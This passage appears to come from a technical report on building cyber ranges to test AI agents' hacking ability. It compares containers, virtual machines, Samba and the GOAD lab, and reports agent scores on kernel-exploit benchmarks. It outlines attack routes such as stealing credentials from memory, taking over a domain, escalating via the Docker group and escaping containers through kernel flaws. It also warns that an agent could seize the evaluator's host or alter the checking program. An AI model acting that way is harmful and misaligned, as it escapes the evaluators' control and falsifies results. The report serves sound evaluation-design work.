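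When she opens the folder, the workstation sends the ticket-granting ticket to the domain controller and requests a second ticket, for the file server. The domain controller lists her groups in this second ticket and encrypts it with the file server's key. The file server decrypts the ticket and uses the list to determine whether she may open the folder. It doesn't have to contact the domain controller, because only the domain controller should be able to make a ticket that the file server's key decrypts.

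Restoring a computer from a snapshot can leave its clock wrong, which can break Kerberos and other login systems. With Kerberos, computers can't log in to each other if their clocks differ by more than a few minutes.

Many networks still allow NTLM, an older protocol that doesn't use tickets. The file server sends the workstation a random number, and the workstation sends back a value calculated from that number and the password's hash (a scrambled form of the password). The domain controller then checks the value.

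Both protocols spare employees from typing their passwords all day by keeping tickets and hashes in the workstation's memory while people are logged in. An intruder with administrator rights on that workstation may be able to take them and act as those people elsewhere in the network. If a domain administrator has recently logged in there, for example to fix a printer, access to that one workstation can be enough for the intruder to take control of the whole domain.

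### Why the domain matters so much

The domain controllers hold the keys of every account, so an intruder who controls one can produce tickets in anyone's name that the servers will accept. Domain administrators are also administrators of every joined computer by default. Group policy, the part of Active Directory that distributes settings, can run a program on all of those computers at once. Companies use it to install software, and ransomware gangs have used it to encrypt computers across whole organisations.

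ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency, has written a guide to recovering the core of Active Directory, which it calls Tier 0, after an attack. The steps for evicting an intruder include reinstalling every domain controller and every other Tier 0 machine. Defenders also have to remove dangerous "control paths", the chains of permissions through which a seemingly unimportant account could regain control of a domain controller.

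Many of the Windows applications that companies have moved into containers still need Active Directory for logins, according to Microsoft's *Configure group Managed Service Accounts (gMSA) for Windows containers*. Google and Amazon also explain to their cloud customers how to connect such containers to a domain.

### Windows containers and their hosts

Windows programs make requests that a Linux kernel does not accept, such as a request to read the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. Containers use their host's kernel, so the programs in a Windows container image cannot run on a Linux host.

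Windows has its own containers, for which Microsoft requires a host running Windows Server 2016 or later, or a professional or enterprise edition of Windows 10 or 11. The containers can run in two isolation modes. With process isolation, they share the host's kernel, much as Linux containers do. With Hyper-V isolation, named after Microsoft's hypervisor, each container runs in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The same image works in either mode.

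According to Microsoft, a container under process isolation must match the host's version of Windows, while Hyper-V isolation also allows earlier versions. Microsoft has since relaxed the matching rule slightly, so a Windows Server 2025 host can run containers made for Windows Server 2022. No version before Server 2016 runs in a container, so a designer who wants an older, badly maintained Windows server cannot use a container for it.

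A range builder with a Linux server would first have to create a Windows virtual machine to hold the Windows containers, which involves much of the work of building a virtual-machine range. If that machine runs on Hyper-V and its containers use Hyper-V isolation, it needs nested virtualization, at least 4 gigabytes of memory and two virtual processors.

Windows containers do suit some targets. Microsoft's web server, IIS, works the same in a container as in a virtual machine, according to Microsoft's advice on moving old applications into containers, and so do scheduled tasks. Other differences would distort a test:

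- Containers have no desktop and don't support Remote Desktop, the Windows service for controlling another computer's screen. Administrators use it constantly, and intruders often use it for lateral movement.
- Programs in a Windows container run with administrator rights unless the designer changes the account. An agent that broke into a web application would then have nothing left to gain from local privilege escalation inside the container.
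- The firewall and Microsoft's antivirus program, Defender, belong to the host. The agent may trigger them, but it can't study or disable them as it could on an ordinary server.

### Why a Windows container cannot join a domain

Microsoft does not allow Windows containers to join a domain. They can't act as domain controllers either, because Microsoft has removed that role from the container images. A container can still run the commands for managing a domain controller remotely.

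A Hyper-V container can't join a domain even though it has its own kernel, so the shared kernel can't be the whole explanation. Microsoft's stated reason is that the directory keeps an entry for each computer even after the computer is gone, so short-lived containers would fill it with outdated entries. AWS's *Configure gMSA for Windows Pods and containers* adds that each new member uses up one of Active Directory's limited supply of identification numbers.

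Neither reason matters much in a test range. The evaluator deletes the whole domain after an attempt, including any leftover entries, and twenty computers would use very few of the available numbers. But Microsoft designed Windows containers for companies that run applications, and range builders have to work within that design.

### Group managed service accounts

Microsoft offers a partial workaround for applications that need domain logins. A Windows container can start with a group managed service account (gMSA) as its network identity. A service account is for a program rather than a person, and several computers can share a gMSA without anyone knowing its password, which Active Directory generates and changes automatically.

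At first this worked only if the container's host had joined the domain, but Microsoft now also supports hosts that have not. The administrator creates an ordinary domain account with permission to fetch the gMSA's password and stores the account's login details in Kubernetes. When a container starts, the host uses those details to get the gMSA's credentials from the domain controller. Microsoft's instructions end with a test in which the container obtains a Kerberos ticket.

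The container receives real Kerberos tickets from a real domain controller, which must be a Windows server outside the container. The container is still not a member of the domain. Google Cloud points out that the container has no computer account, which some applications use to reach files or databases on other servers. Containers that share a group managed service account (gMSA) also look like the same user to the rest of the network. *KEP-689*, the proposal that brought these accounts to Kubernetes, explicitly excludes Linux applications.

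A range could use a gMSA to give a containerised web application access to a company database. If an agent took over the application, it could act in the domain with that account's permissions, as an intruder could in a company that runs Windows containers. But the account would not represent older service accounts well, because those often have a password that an administrator chose years ago and never changed. The range would also still need at least one Windows virtual machine.

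### Samba as a substitute

Samba is free software that lets Linux computers share files with Windows ones. It can also act as a domain controller, and it can do so in a container because it is an ordinary Linux program. In the mailing-list discussion *Samba-AD in Docker* (2023), a member of a project that publishes Samba container images reported successfully running a domain controller in Docker, Podman (a similar program) and Kubernetes, mainly to test file-server software. A test range would use it similarly, for a short time and with no real employees depending on it.

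Tranquil IT's *Samba-AD documentation* lists the Active Directory features that Samba reproduces: the directory, name lookup, time synchronisation, Kerberos logins, replication between domain controllers, and security settings through group policy. Windows computers can join a Samba domain in the usual way. In *Protocol differences between RFC and Active Directory?*, Bartlett (2022), a Samba developer, told a user to assume that Samba generally behaves as Windows does, particularly for domains with the features of Windows Server 2008 R2.

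Samba's *Windows 2012 Server compatibility* lists many gaps. Samba does not replicate the shared folder that holds group policy files, and it only partly supports trusts and forests. It also lacks the service that Microsoft's command-line tools use to manage a domain, and Windows Management Instrumentation, which administrators and intruders both use to control Windows computers remotely.

The list dates from several years ago, and Samba now matches Windows more closely. Version 4.19 added a first, partial implementation of the features Microsoft introduced between 2012 and 2016. Version 4.21 copied how Windows handles expired passwords on accounts that log in with smart cards. LWN's *Samba 4.24.0 Available for Download* (2026) reports further changes to Kerberos, and Samba's developers were still correcting that version in October (Samba, 2026). A designer therefore has to check each planned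 weakness against the Samba version in the image.

Samba reproduces weaknesses in a domain's configuration much better than flaws in Microsoft's code. If a service account has a weak password, or a junior employee's account has permission to reset an administrator's password, that weakness is stored in the directory and can be copied to Samba. Samba doesn't reproduce programming mistakes in Windows services, because its developers wrote their own code, which has its own mistakes. A Samba range can therefore test whether an agent understands permissions and tickets, but it is a poor test of whether the agent can exploit an unpatched Windows server.

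Samba also replaces only the domain controller. If all the other hosts are Linux containers, the domain has no Windows workstations for employees to log in to. A designer could add workstations as virtual machines, but the same equipment could then run a Windows domain controller too.

The table compares the three options. "Partial" means that some attacks on that part of the domain would work as they do on a company's network and others would not.

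| Part of the domain | Linux containers with Samba | Windows containers with a gMSA | Windows virtual machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directory | Partial: most contents and permissions, weak support for trusts | Absent: needs a domain controller elsewhere | Real |
| Kerberos | Partial: ordinary logins work, some newer features differ | Partial: real tickets, but only for shared service accounts | Real |
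| NTLM | Partial: Samba's version of the protocol | Partial: for services only | Real |
| Certificate services, which issue digital certificates that can replace passwords | Absent: another certificate program would not copy Microsoft's settings | Absent | Real, if the designer installs them |
| Group policy | Partial: Samba stores it, but there are no Windows computers to apply it | Absent: applies to domain members | Real |
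| Credentials in a workstation's memory | Absent | Absent: nobody can log in to a desktop | Real, if somebody has logged in |
| Endpoint protection (security software on each computer) | Absent in its Windows form | Partial: belongs to the host | Real, if the designer leaves it on |

Virtual machines make every part possible, but the designer still has to set several of them up. For example, a workstation that nobody has logged in to since it started has no employee's credentials in its memory, so the designer has to write a script that logs someone in or restore a snapshot taken while someone was logged in.

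### Game of Active Directory

Building a convincing domain takes weeks or months, so many people start from Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a free lab that AI researchers also use to test agents. Its creator, Cyril Servières, works at the security company Orange Cyberdefense and writes under the name Mayfly277. Orange Cyberdefense's *GOAD* says he built it mostly in his own time, to give penetration testers (people whom companies pay to attack their networks) somewhere to practise. The full lab has five virtual machines, with names from *Game of Thrones*:

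| Machine | Domain | Role | Windows Server version | Defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kingslanding | sevenkingdoms.local | Domain controller | 2019 | On |
| winterfell | north.sevenkingdoms.local | Domain controller | 2019 | On |
| castelblack | north.sevenkingdoms.local | Web and database server | 2019 | Off |
| meereen | essos.local | Domain controller | 2016 | On |
| braavos | essos.local | Database server | 2016 | On |

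The "north" domain is a child of "sevenkingdoms", and the two form one forest. Mayfly277 added "essos", a separate forest, in *Game Of Active Directory v2* so that people could practise moving from one forest to another. The two database servers are linked, so access to one may lead to the other. The lab also includes certificate services. Anyone can get a list of winterfell's users without logging in.

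Moving to containers would remove almost all of this. Samba's weak support for trusts would make the boundary between the two forests less distinct, and the certificate services would be missing. GOAD itself is an incomplete imitation of a company. All five machines are servers, so an agent never has to find the one interesting workstation among hundreds, and nobody is reading email or opening documents.

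Orange Cyberdefense recommends at least 24 gigabytes of memory for GOAD, or just under 5 gigabytes per machine. That is three times the memory that GoibhniUWE's 16 containers had. GOAD takes about 77 gigabytes of disk space, or about 115 with the Windows and Ubuntu images that the installer uses to make the machines, before any snapshots. The Windows copies are free trial versions that last 180 days.

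GOAD also has smaller and harder versions. OWASP's *Game of Active Directory*, an entry in a directory of deliberately vulnerable software, lists GOAD-Light with three virtual machines and MINILAB with two. Despite having fewer machines, GOAD-Light still needs 20 gigabytes of memory. Mayfly277's *Dracarys* describes the lab of that name as a challenge for experienced players. The lab has two Windows Server 2025 machines and an Ubuntu Linux server in the same domain, and the player starts by attacking the Linux server.

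#### Building and resetting the lab

GOAD's installer can create the machines with VirtualBox or VMware on a personal computer, on a Proxmox server, or in Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud. It then uses Ansible to set up the domains, users and weaknesses. Ansible can run in a Docker container so that the user doesn't have to install it. A study that mentions both GOAD and Docker may therefore have used Docker only for the installation. Readers could also mistake GOAD's machines for containers because OWASP's entry files GOAD in a collection called "container", although it describes the labs as virtual machines.

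Ludus, open-source software that runs on Proxmox, can also build GOAD. It creates a whole range from one configuration file, which sets each machine's template, memory, processors and network. In *Automating GOAD and Live Malware Labs*, Palmer and Chen give the first domain controller 4 gigabytes of memory and two processors. Ludus' *Game of Active Directory (GOAD)* says the official installer takes a few hours and tells users to take a snapshot of the clean lab when it finishes.

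Domain controllers need some care with snapshots, because they track the directory changes they exchange with one another. If a domain controller returns to an earlier state without detecting it, its record of those changes could conflict with the others' records. Windows can guard against this if the hypervisor supports the feature. According to Microsoft's *Things to consider when you host Active Directory domain controllers*, the hypervisor gives the machine a new identifier when it starts from a snapshot, and the domain controller then behaves as if someone had restored it from a backup.

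Palmer and Chen, who write for the security company Elastic, also used Ludus to install Elastic's monitoring program on every machine. It records processes, files, network connections and registry changes from inside each kernel, which container targets don't allow. They set it to detect attacks without blocking them, so an evaluator can find out whether an agent would have raised an alarm, but not whether it could have continued against software that blocks attacks.

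#### How hard GOAD is

GOAD contains far more weaknesses than a real company's network should have. Orange Cyberdefense says it is too easy to be a realistic challenge, because its purpose is to fit as many weaknesses as possible into one lab. Taking over a GOAD domain shows that an agent can find and complete at least one of many attack routes. It is weaker evidence that the agent could take over a domain where an administrator has closed most of those routes.

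For a harder test, Orange Cyberdefense suggests a version called Ninja Hacker Academy. According to the description that Ludus reproduces, the player must start from a web server and become administrator of two domains, and every machine is up to date with Defender switched on.

Familiarity with the lab is a bigger problem when testing AI than when training people. GOAD's public installation files contain its user names, passwords and weaknesses, and its users can follow a published guide. Palmer and Chen's article describes a complete attack on the lab and names the accounts and servers involved. A language model's training data may include all of this, and a server called winterfell is easy to recognise. An evaluator can easily change the names and passwords, but the routes through the network stay the same unless someone redesigns them.

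### What an all-Linux network leaves unmeasured

An agent in a Linux range explores the network mostly by scanning addresses and reading files. In a domain, almost any employee's account can look up the other users, groups and computers in the directory, along with many of the permissions between them. The hard part is working out which of several thousand accounts leads to control of the domain, and through how many intermediate steps. A Linux range with a few planted passwords doesn't test this kind of planning, but one with Samba or a similar login system for Linux could test some of it.

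Counting captured computers, the usual way of scoring, is also not meaningful in a Windows domain, where an agent might spend most of an attempt on a single server and then gain every computer at once. The count is a reasonable measure of progress in *AgentCyberRange*, which leaves out Windows domains, because each computer there takes separate work to capture. Capturing half the computers in a Linux range is therefore not comparable to capturing half of those in a domain.

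Defender is missing too. Four of GOAD's five machines run it by default, and an agent that copies a well-known attack tool onto one of them may find that the file has disappeared. The agent then has to work out why and find another method.

It is hard to say which way this biases a result. A model that does well against Linux web applications might do worse in a domain, where the protocols are more complicated and a mistake can lock an account. It might also do better, since attacks on Active Directory have been documented in great detail for years and the standard tools run on the Linux attacker machine. A Linux score alone is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what the agent would do in a Windows network.

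## Local privilege escalation and kernel exploits

Containers also rule out some attacks on Linux computers. An agent can become root on a Linux server by exploiting a configuration mistake or a kernel flaw. Most configuration mistakes work the same way in a container as on a full server, but kernel flaws don't, because a container has no kernel of its own.

### Faults of configuration

Ordinary users sometimes need to do things that only root may do, and Linux has several controlled ways to let them. The program sudo runs certain commands as root for users whom an administrator has listed. A program marked "setuid" runs with its owner's rights rather than those of the user who starts it. The command for changing a password needs this mark because it has to edit a file that only root can write to. Administrators can grant too many rights through either method. For example, if sudo lets an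 employee run a text editor as root, the employee can change any file on the server.

Other mistakes involve scheduled jobs or secrets. A job that runs as root may call a script that any user can edit. An administrator may use the same password for a database and the root account, or leave a private key in a folder that others can read.

*Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (2026) tests how well small language models can exploit such mistakes. It uses a public collection of 12 cases, and in each one the attacker starts with an ordinary account on the server. The table groups the cases by type and lists what each type would need in a container.

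| Type of mistake | Cases | In a container |
|---|---|---|
| Sudo rules and setuid programs | 3 | Works by default |
| Weak or reused passwords | 3 | Works |
| Secrets in configuration files or command histories | 3 | Works |
| Scheduled jobs | 2 | Works if the designer runs a job scheduler |
| Membership of the Docker group | 1 | Needs a Docker service that the target can use |

Members of the Docker group can start containers, and because Docker normally runs as root, they can give a container access to all of the server's files. To plant this weakness in a target that is itself a container, the designer would have to either run a second copy of Docker inside it, which normally requires privileged mode, or connect it to the Docker service on the physical host. In either case, the agent could go on to take over the physical host. If the target were a virtual machine, the agent would take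 over only the target, as the designer intended.

Docker and Kubernetes both have an option that stops programs in a container from gaining privileges when they start. An evaluator who turns it on to confine the agent also disables sudo and every other setuid program, which makes three of the twelve cases unusable even though the image still contains them.

An image can also include an old version of sudo with a flaw in its code. The flaw is a programming error rather than a configuration mistake, but it can still be exploited in a container because sudo is part of the container's files. All the targets of Liu and colleagues share one kernel, so their planted routes to root have to use faulty settings or programs, unless they meant the agent to take over the whole server.

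### Root inside a container

An agent that exploits one of these mistakes in a container becomes root there, but has less power than root on an ordinary server. Unless the administrator has turned on user namespaces, the kernel treats the container's root as the same account as the physical host's root. Capabilities, seccomp and the container's separate view of files and processes limit what this root can do.

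Linux divides root's powers into about forty capabilities. Docker gives a container's root fourteen of them by default. With these, root can change a file's owner, switch to another account, or run a service on the low-numbered ports that Linux reserves for root. It cannot load code into the kernel, mount a disk, set the clock, or change firewall rules.

Seccomp filters system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. Docker's default filter blocks a few dozen of the several hundred calls, mostly ones that ordinary applications never need. Kubernetes applies no filter unless the administrator enables one. A particular kernel exploit may therefore be blocked when a range runs on Docker but allowed when the range runs on Kubernetes, even with the same images and kernel version.

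User namespaces also limit what root can do. A process can hold every capability within its own user namespace, but the kernel accepts them only for things that belong to that namespace, such as its own network interfaces. But on many Linux systems, an ordinary user can create a user namespace, become root inside it, and then call parts of the kernel that only root could otherwise reach. Many kernel exploits start this way and use flaws in those parts. Docker's default filter stops programs in a container from creating user namespaces, but an employee logged in to an ordinary server may be able to create them.

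These limits have little effect on a test that only checks whether the agent became root, since a container's root can still write a marker file in a root-owned directory. They matter if the evaluator wants to know what the agent does as root. On a real server, the agent might change the firewall or load a kernel module to hide its programs from security software, but in a container it can do neither.

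### A kernel exploit in a container range

Suppose the agent has logged in to the file server in the three-server example, finds no mistake it can use, and looks for a kernel exploit instead. The designer built the server's image from a five-year-old version of Ubuntu to represent a neglected machine, and its system files still name that version. But the server uses the physical host's kernel, which the evaluator updated last week, so an exploit that suits the old Ubuntu version fails. A real server of that age might well have been vulnerable, so the test understates the agent's ability.

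The filter can have the same effect even when the kernel is vulnerable. Copy Fail is a Linux kernel flaw that the company Theori's AI system found in 2026, in about an hour from a single prompt. It lets anyone with an account become root on several major versions of Linux. According to the security company Bugcrowd, an attacker needs access to AF_ALG, the interface through which programs use the kernel's encryption functions. Where a filter already blocks AF_ALG, Bugcrowd advises administrators to patch at their normal pace. Such a filter would stop an agent in a container from using the flaw, but an ordinary login on a company's file server usually has no filter.

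If the exploit works, the agent gains control of the physical host and every container on it. If the range is scored the way Liu and colleagues score theirs, the agent could put a marker file in every root-owned directory and receive full marks without moving laterally. It could also alter the checking program if that program runs on the same host. Bugcrowd lists sandboxes for AI-written code among the systems most at risk from Copy Fail.

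The agent may also crash the kernel, which often happens when an exploit nearly works. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often managed to trigger a flaw and crash the kernel but could not gain precise control of its memory. In a virtual-machine range, a crash stops one target, which the evaluator can restart, but in a container range it stops all the targets, the attacker machine and any other attempts on the same physical host.

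#### Servers with different kernels

A company's servers rarely all run the same kernel, so a kernel flaw may affect only some of them. Dirty Pipe, a Linux flaw that became public in March 2022, let any user change files they only had permission to read, including files that control who can become root. It entered the kernel in version 5.8, and developers fixed it in versions 5.10.102, 5.15.25 and 5.16.11. The table shows which servers in an invented company would be vulnerable to Dirty Pipe, and what would happen if a designer rebuilt the company on each substrate.

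| Server | Company's kernel | Company, or copy on virtual machines | Containers on a patched host | Containers on a vulnerable host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web server | 5.4 | Safe | Safe | Vulnerable |
| File server | 5.10.50 | Vulnerable | Safe | Vulnerable |
| Database | 5.15.60 | Safe | Safe | Vulnerable |

In the company, an agent has to work out that only the file server is vulnerable to this attack. Neither container range tests that, because all three servers are safe in one and vulnerable in the other. The designer could run the containers on machines with different kernels, but would then need a separate physical or virtual machine for each kernel version.

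Docker's default filter would not have stopped Dirty Pipe, which uses only system calls that ordinary programs need. The flaw could also interfere with resets between attempts. The kernel keeps recently used files in memory, where containers made from the same image can share one copy of its files. Dirty Pipe changes that copy, so a change the agent makes on one target can appear on others built from the same image, and may still be there after the evaluator deletes and recreates the containers.

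### Kernel targets in AI benchmarks

The two main benchmarks that test AI agents on kernel flaws run each kernel target in a virtual machine. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 known flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine) and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the agent receives the source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw. It has two hours to turn these into a working attack and retrieve a secret flag.

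The ordinary programs and V8 run in containers. For a kernel target, the benchmark starts a new virtual machine under KVM each time the agent connects. Inside it, a program called nsjail restricts the agent's capabilities and namespaces, much as Docker would. The flag is on a disk device that even root inside a user namespace cannot open, so the agent must take control of the kernel and break out of nsjail. If it succeeds, it controls only a temporary virtual machine, not the evaluator's server.

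The table shows how many flaws the strongest models exploited in the May 2026 results. The last column gives the kernel attacks that still worked when Wang and colleagues repeated them with standard defences on. These defences load the kernel at a random address in memory and prevent ordinary users from creating user namespaces.

| Model | Ordinary programs (of 520) | V8 (of 185) | Kernel (of 193) | Kernel, with defences |
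|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Mythos Preview did best on both groups of targets that run in containers, but GPT-5.5 exploited nearly twice as many kernel flaws. GPT-5.4 exploited 53 flaws in the container groups and only one in the kernel. A model's results on container targets are therefore a poor guide to its performance against a kernel. The kernel counts are small, and each model had only one attempt per task, so the order of the top two could change with more runs. The gap between those two and the other models is clearer, and Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that only two of the reported models could frequently exploit the kernel.

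Wang and colleagues give several reasons why kernel flaws are harder to exploit. Other processes constantly change the kernel's memory, so an attacker can't easily predict its layout. Many of the flaws depend on timing that the attacker only partly controls, and a crash leaves little information about what went wrong. A different version or build setting can change the kernel's behaviour so much that an exploit needs redesigning. Even if an evaluator were willing to risk the physical host, a container range would test an agent against only one kernel build at a time.

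Scores on *ExploitGym* have risen quickly since May, when Mythos Preview's 157 successes came to about 17%. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of its GPT-6 Astra model for security work, on November 5, 2026. It scored 48.5%, compared with 32.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). The newer percentages combine all three groups of targets, so they do not show how much of the improvement was in kernel attacks.

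#### Parts of a kernel exploit

Jang and colleagues tested a narrower skill with KEX-bench, a set of 45 tasks based on 40 known flaws in the Linux and Windows kernels. An agent has to achieve one specified effect that an exploit could build on, such as reading or overwriting a secret value in the kernel's memory, but it doesn't have to become root. In the Linux tasks, each attempt runs as an ordinary user in a clean virtual machine with the vulnerable kernel. The secret values change each time a machine boots, so an agent cannot succeed by reusing an old answer.

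The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, solved 14 of the 25 Linux tasks when it had only a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. With a working example that triggered the flaw, it solved 23. In five additional complete runs with such examples, GPT-5.4 solved between 8 and 13 of the Linux tasks each time but 21 of them at least once, so a single run can miss much of what a model can do.

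#### New flaws in a patched kernel

Both benchmarks use flaws that developers have already fixed, so an evaluator can protect a container range against them by updating the host. Agents can now find new flaws as well. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 4, 2026) describes a run in which the company's agents found 948 Linux kernel flaws that allow local privilege escalation, confirmed them and wrote patches. The run cost $1.2 million in model use. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) puts this at roughly $1,280 per flaw and reports that the agents built a working root exploit for each. According to Bot Mutiny, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited 166 with the same software around it.

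An updated kernel is therefore weaker protection for a container range than it used to be. The average cost of $1,280 comes from a bulk search of the kernel, and an agent may have much less time and money during an intrusion test. A container's filter and reduced capabilities may also keep the agent from reaching some of the flaws. But an evaluator who gives a strong model a large budget can't rule out that it will find a new flaw in the host's kernel during the test.

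### Studies of agents on single Linux machines

Researchers have also tested privilege escalation by itself, on one Linux machine at a time. In *LLMs as Hackers* (2023), an early study of this kind, a script creates new Debian virtual machines with Vagrant for each run and uses Ansible to set up a root account and an ordinary one. The agent tries to gain root access from the ordinary account, and the script then destroys the machines. *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* likewise gives each of its 12 cases a separate Debian virtual machine with one planted mistake.

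Containers could host all 12 cases without special risk, except the one involving the Docker group. Virtual machines still make the work simpler, because they come with a job scheduler and the usual setuid programs, among which the agent has to find the faulty one. They also allow kernel exploits, which is one reason Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) give for choosing them in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*

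Kernel exploits may be undesirable in a study of configuration mistakes, however. Counting every attempt in which the agent becomes root mixes up agents that found the planted mistake with agents that attacked an outdated kernel. This has become a practical problem. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview wrote its own privilege escalation exploits for Linux and other operating systems. In *ExploitGym*, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but used the intended flaw for only 120 of them. Agents sometimes found an easier flaw close to the intended one, and sometimes decided that the intended flaw was unusable and searched elsewhere.

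An evaluator can reduce the problem by patching the guest's kernel, or can check afterwards how the agent became root. Wang and colleagues have AI models read the record of each successful attempt and judge which flaw it used. Human experts also judged 58 of the attempts, and one model agreed with them on all 58 and another on 56. The same check would work for a container range, where it could also reveal that an agent reached a target through the shared kernel.

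### Local escalation on Windows

On Windows, too, an intruder can use configuration mistakes or kernel flaws. A service with full system rights may start a program file that any user can replace, or an installer may leave an administrator's password in a readable file. Kernel flaws are often in drivers, the parts of the kernel that handle devices, disks and network connections.

Windows containers that share their host's kernel have the same problem with kernel exploits as Linux containers. Jang and colleagues used virtual machines for Windows as well, in pairs. One runs the vulnerable version of Windows, and the other runs a debugger that can inspect the first machine's kernel even after it crashes. The agent has to write a given value to a given address in kernel memory, because an intruder who can do that can usually become administrator.

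The best agents solved only 1 of the 20 Windows tasks when given a description and patch, and Opus 4.6 solved 8 when given a working example. Both scores are far below those for Linux, but that doesn't prove Windows is harder to attack, because the agents could read the Linux kernel's source code but had to analyse compiled drivers for Windows. The tools, limits and kinds of task also differed.

Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested its Mythos model on 21 Windows kernel flaws that became public in January and February, after the model's training data ended. Mythos crashed Windows with 18 of them and built eight different exploits. The first exploit took 31 minutes and the longest took about 5.7 hours, nearly three times as long as Liu and colleagues allow for an attempt on an entire range.

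## Startup time, density and the cost of repeated trials

An AI agent that breaks into a range on one attempt may fail on the next, so an evaluator has to repeat the whole attack many times, each on a fresh network, to estimate how often the agent succeeds.

### How many runs a success rate needs

In one test from *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of planning and scheduling problems, the same agent attempted 107 tasks three times each. It solved 47 at least once, but only 14 all three times. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 60,000 programming runs, in which the score from a single pass through the SWE-bench Verified benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, enough to hide a typical improvement from one system to the next. Averaging over 500 tasks already evens out much of the luck in those scores. A cyber range is one long task, so a single run yields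 only a success or a failure, or a count of captured computers.

A 95% confidence interval gives the true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. If *p* is the share of successes in *n* runs and *z* is 1.96, the Wilson method puts the limits at

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1−*p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The table uses the Wilson method and the whole number of successes closest to 30%. The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), is unreliable with few runs. For one success in three, it gives a lower limit of −20%.

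| Successes | Observed rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 33% | 6% to 79% |
| 4 of 12 | 33% | 14% to 61% |
| 15 of 50 | 30% | 19% to 44% |

Three runs give only a very rough estimate of an agent's success rate. An agent with a true rate of 30% fails all three about a third of the time, and would then look incapable. The confidence interval from 50 runs is about half as wide as the one from 12, and halving it again would take about 200 runs.

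Comparing two models takes even more runs. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, an early version of Claude Mythos completed one of AISI's company networks in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version in 6 of 10. The confidence intervals for these success rates, 11% to 60% and 31% to 83%, overlap a great deal. Two models with the same true rate of 45% would differ by three or more successes in 10 attempts each about one time in four. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 30% and 60%, an evaluator needs about 40 runs of each model. For true rates of 30% and 40%, the evaluator needs about 350 runs of each.

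Evaluators also have to decide how to score repeated attempts. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports both the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds and the chance that all of them do. For an agent that succeeds 30% of the time, three attempts give 66% on the first measure and 3% on the second. The second matters to a company that relies on an agent for daily work. The first better fits an intruder who can try again, although on a real network a failed attempt may alert the defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* reports each model's best result on some of its networks, which is a fair comparison only if every model had the same number of attempts.

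*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes the precision of an estimate from the consistency of the agent. More runs improve only the precision, and they don't show how the agent would do on a different network. *RangeFactory* (2026), which builds ranges from containers, runs each model only once on each range under a given condition. This is a reasonable way to get an average over many ranges, but it leaves the success rate on any one range almost unknown.

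### Building, starting, waiting and resetting

People use "start-up time" to mean the time it takes to build a range, start it, wait for its services to become ready, or reset it. Building a range means installing its software, creating accounts, planting weaknesses and saving the result as images or templates. This can take hours, as with Game of Active Directory (GOAD), but it happens only once. The other three steps happen on every run.

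In 2023, Chouliaras et al. timed how long containers and virtual machines took to start on the same platform. One container took 9 seconds and ten took 16, while one small Linux virtual machine took 17 seconds and ten took 77. They call the increase for virtual machines exponential, but it is closer to linear, at about 7 seconds for each extra machine.

These figures probably exaggerate the difference in startup time. The paper's installation instructions select QEMU's software emulation rather than KVM, which uses the processor's support for virtualization. If the tests used software emulation, the virtual machines started more slowly than they would have with KVM. The figures may also understate the difference in memory, because each virtual machine had only 512 megabytes, too little for many real servers.

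Containers also start more slowly when their server is busy. Scarbrough ran 96 pods on three small nodes in 2019. A pod started in a few seconds when nothing else was running, but took almost a minute when the whole network was running. The network kept the processors 60–80% busy before anyone used it.

Windows servers are slower to start. AWS's *Launch Microsoft Windows Server instances on Amazon EC2 up to 65% faster* reports that a server made from a customer's own image typically takes 242 seconds to launch. Much of that time goes to steps that Windows has to complete the first time it starts, including reboots. AWS can complete these steps beforehand in about 15 minutes and save the result as snapshots, which reduces the launch time to about 85 seconds. AWS's standard images, which it prepares in the same way, take about 45 seconds. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Introduces Simplified Configuration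 for Faster Windows Instance Launches* (2025) still gives the saving as up to 65%.

A range can avoid these first-start steps. Windows needs them because each copy of a server normally gets its own identity. Copies of a whole range run on separate networks, so the servers in each copy can keep the same names and accounts. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) uses Crate, a range that the Swedish Defence Research Agency has run since 2008. Crate's operators can set up a network of virtual machines, including Windows domains, adjust it by hand, take a snapshot and return the whole network to that state at any time.

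#### Waiting until the network works

A container counts as started when its first program launches, but a database inside it may need longer before it accepts connections. In a Windows domain, the other computers depend on the domain controllers, so employees' logins may fail until the controllers are ready. An agent that begins too early may enter the right password, see an error and try something else.

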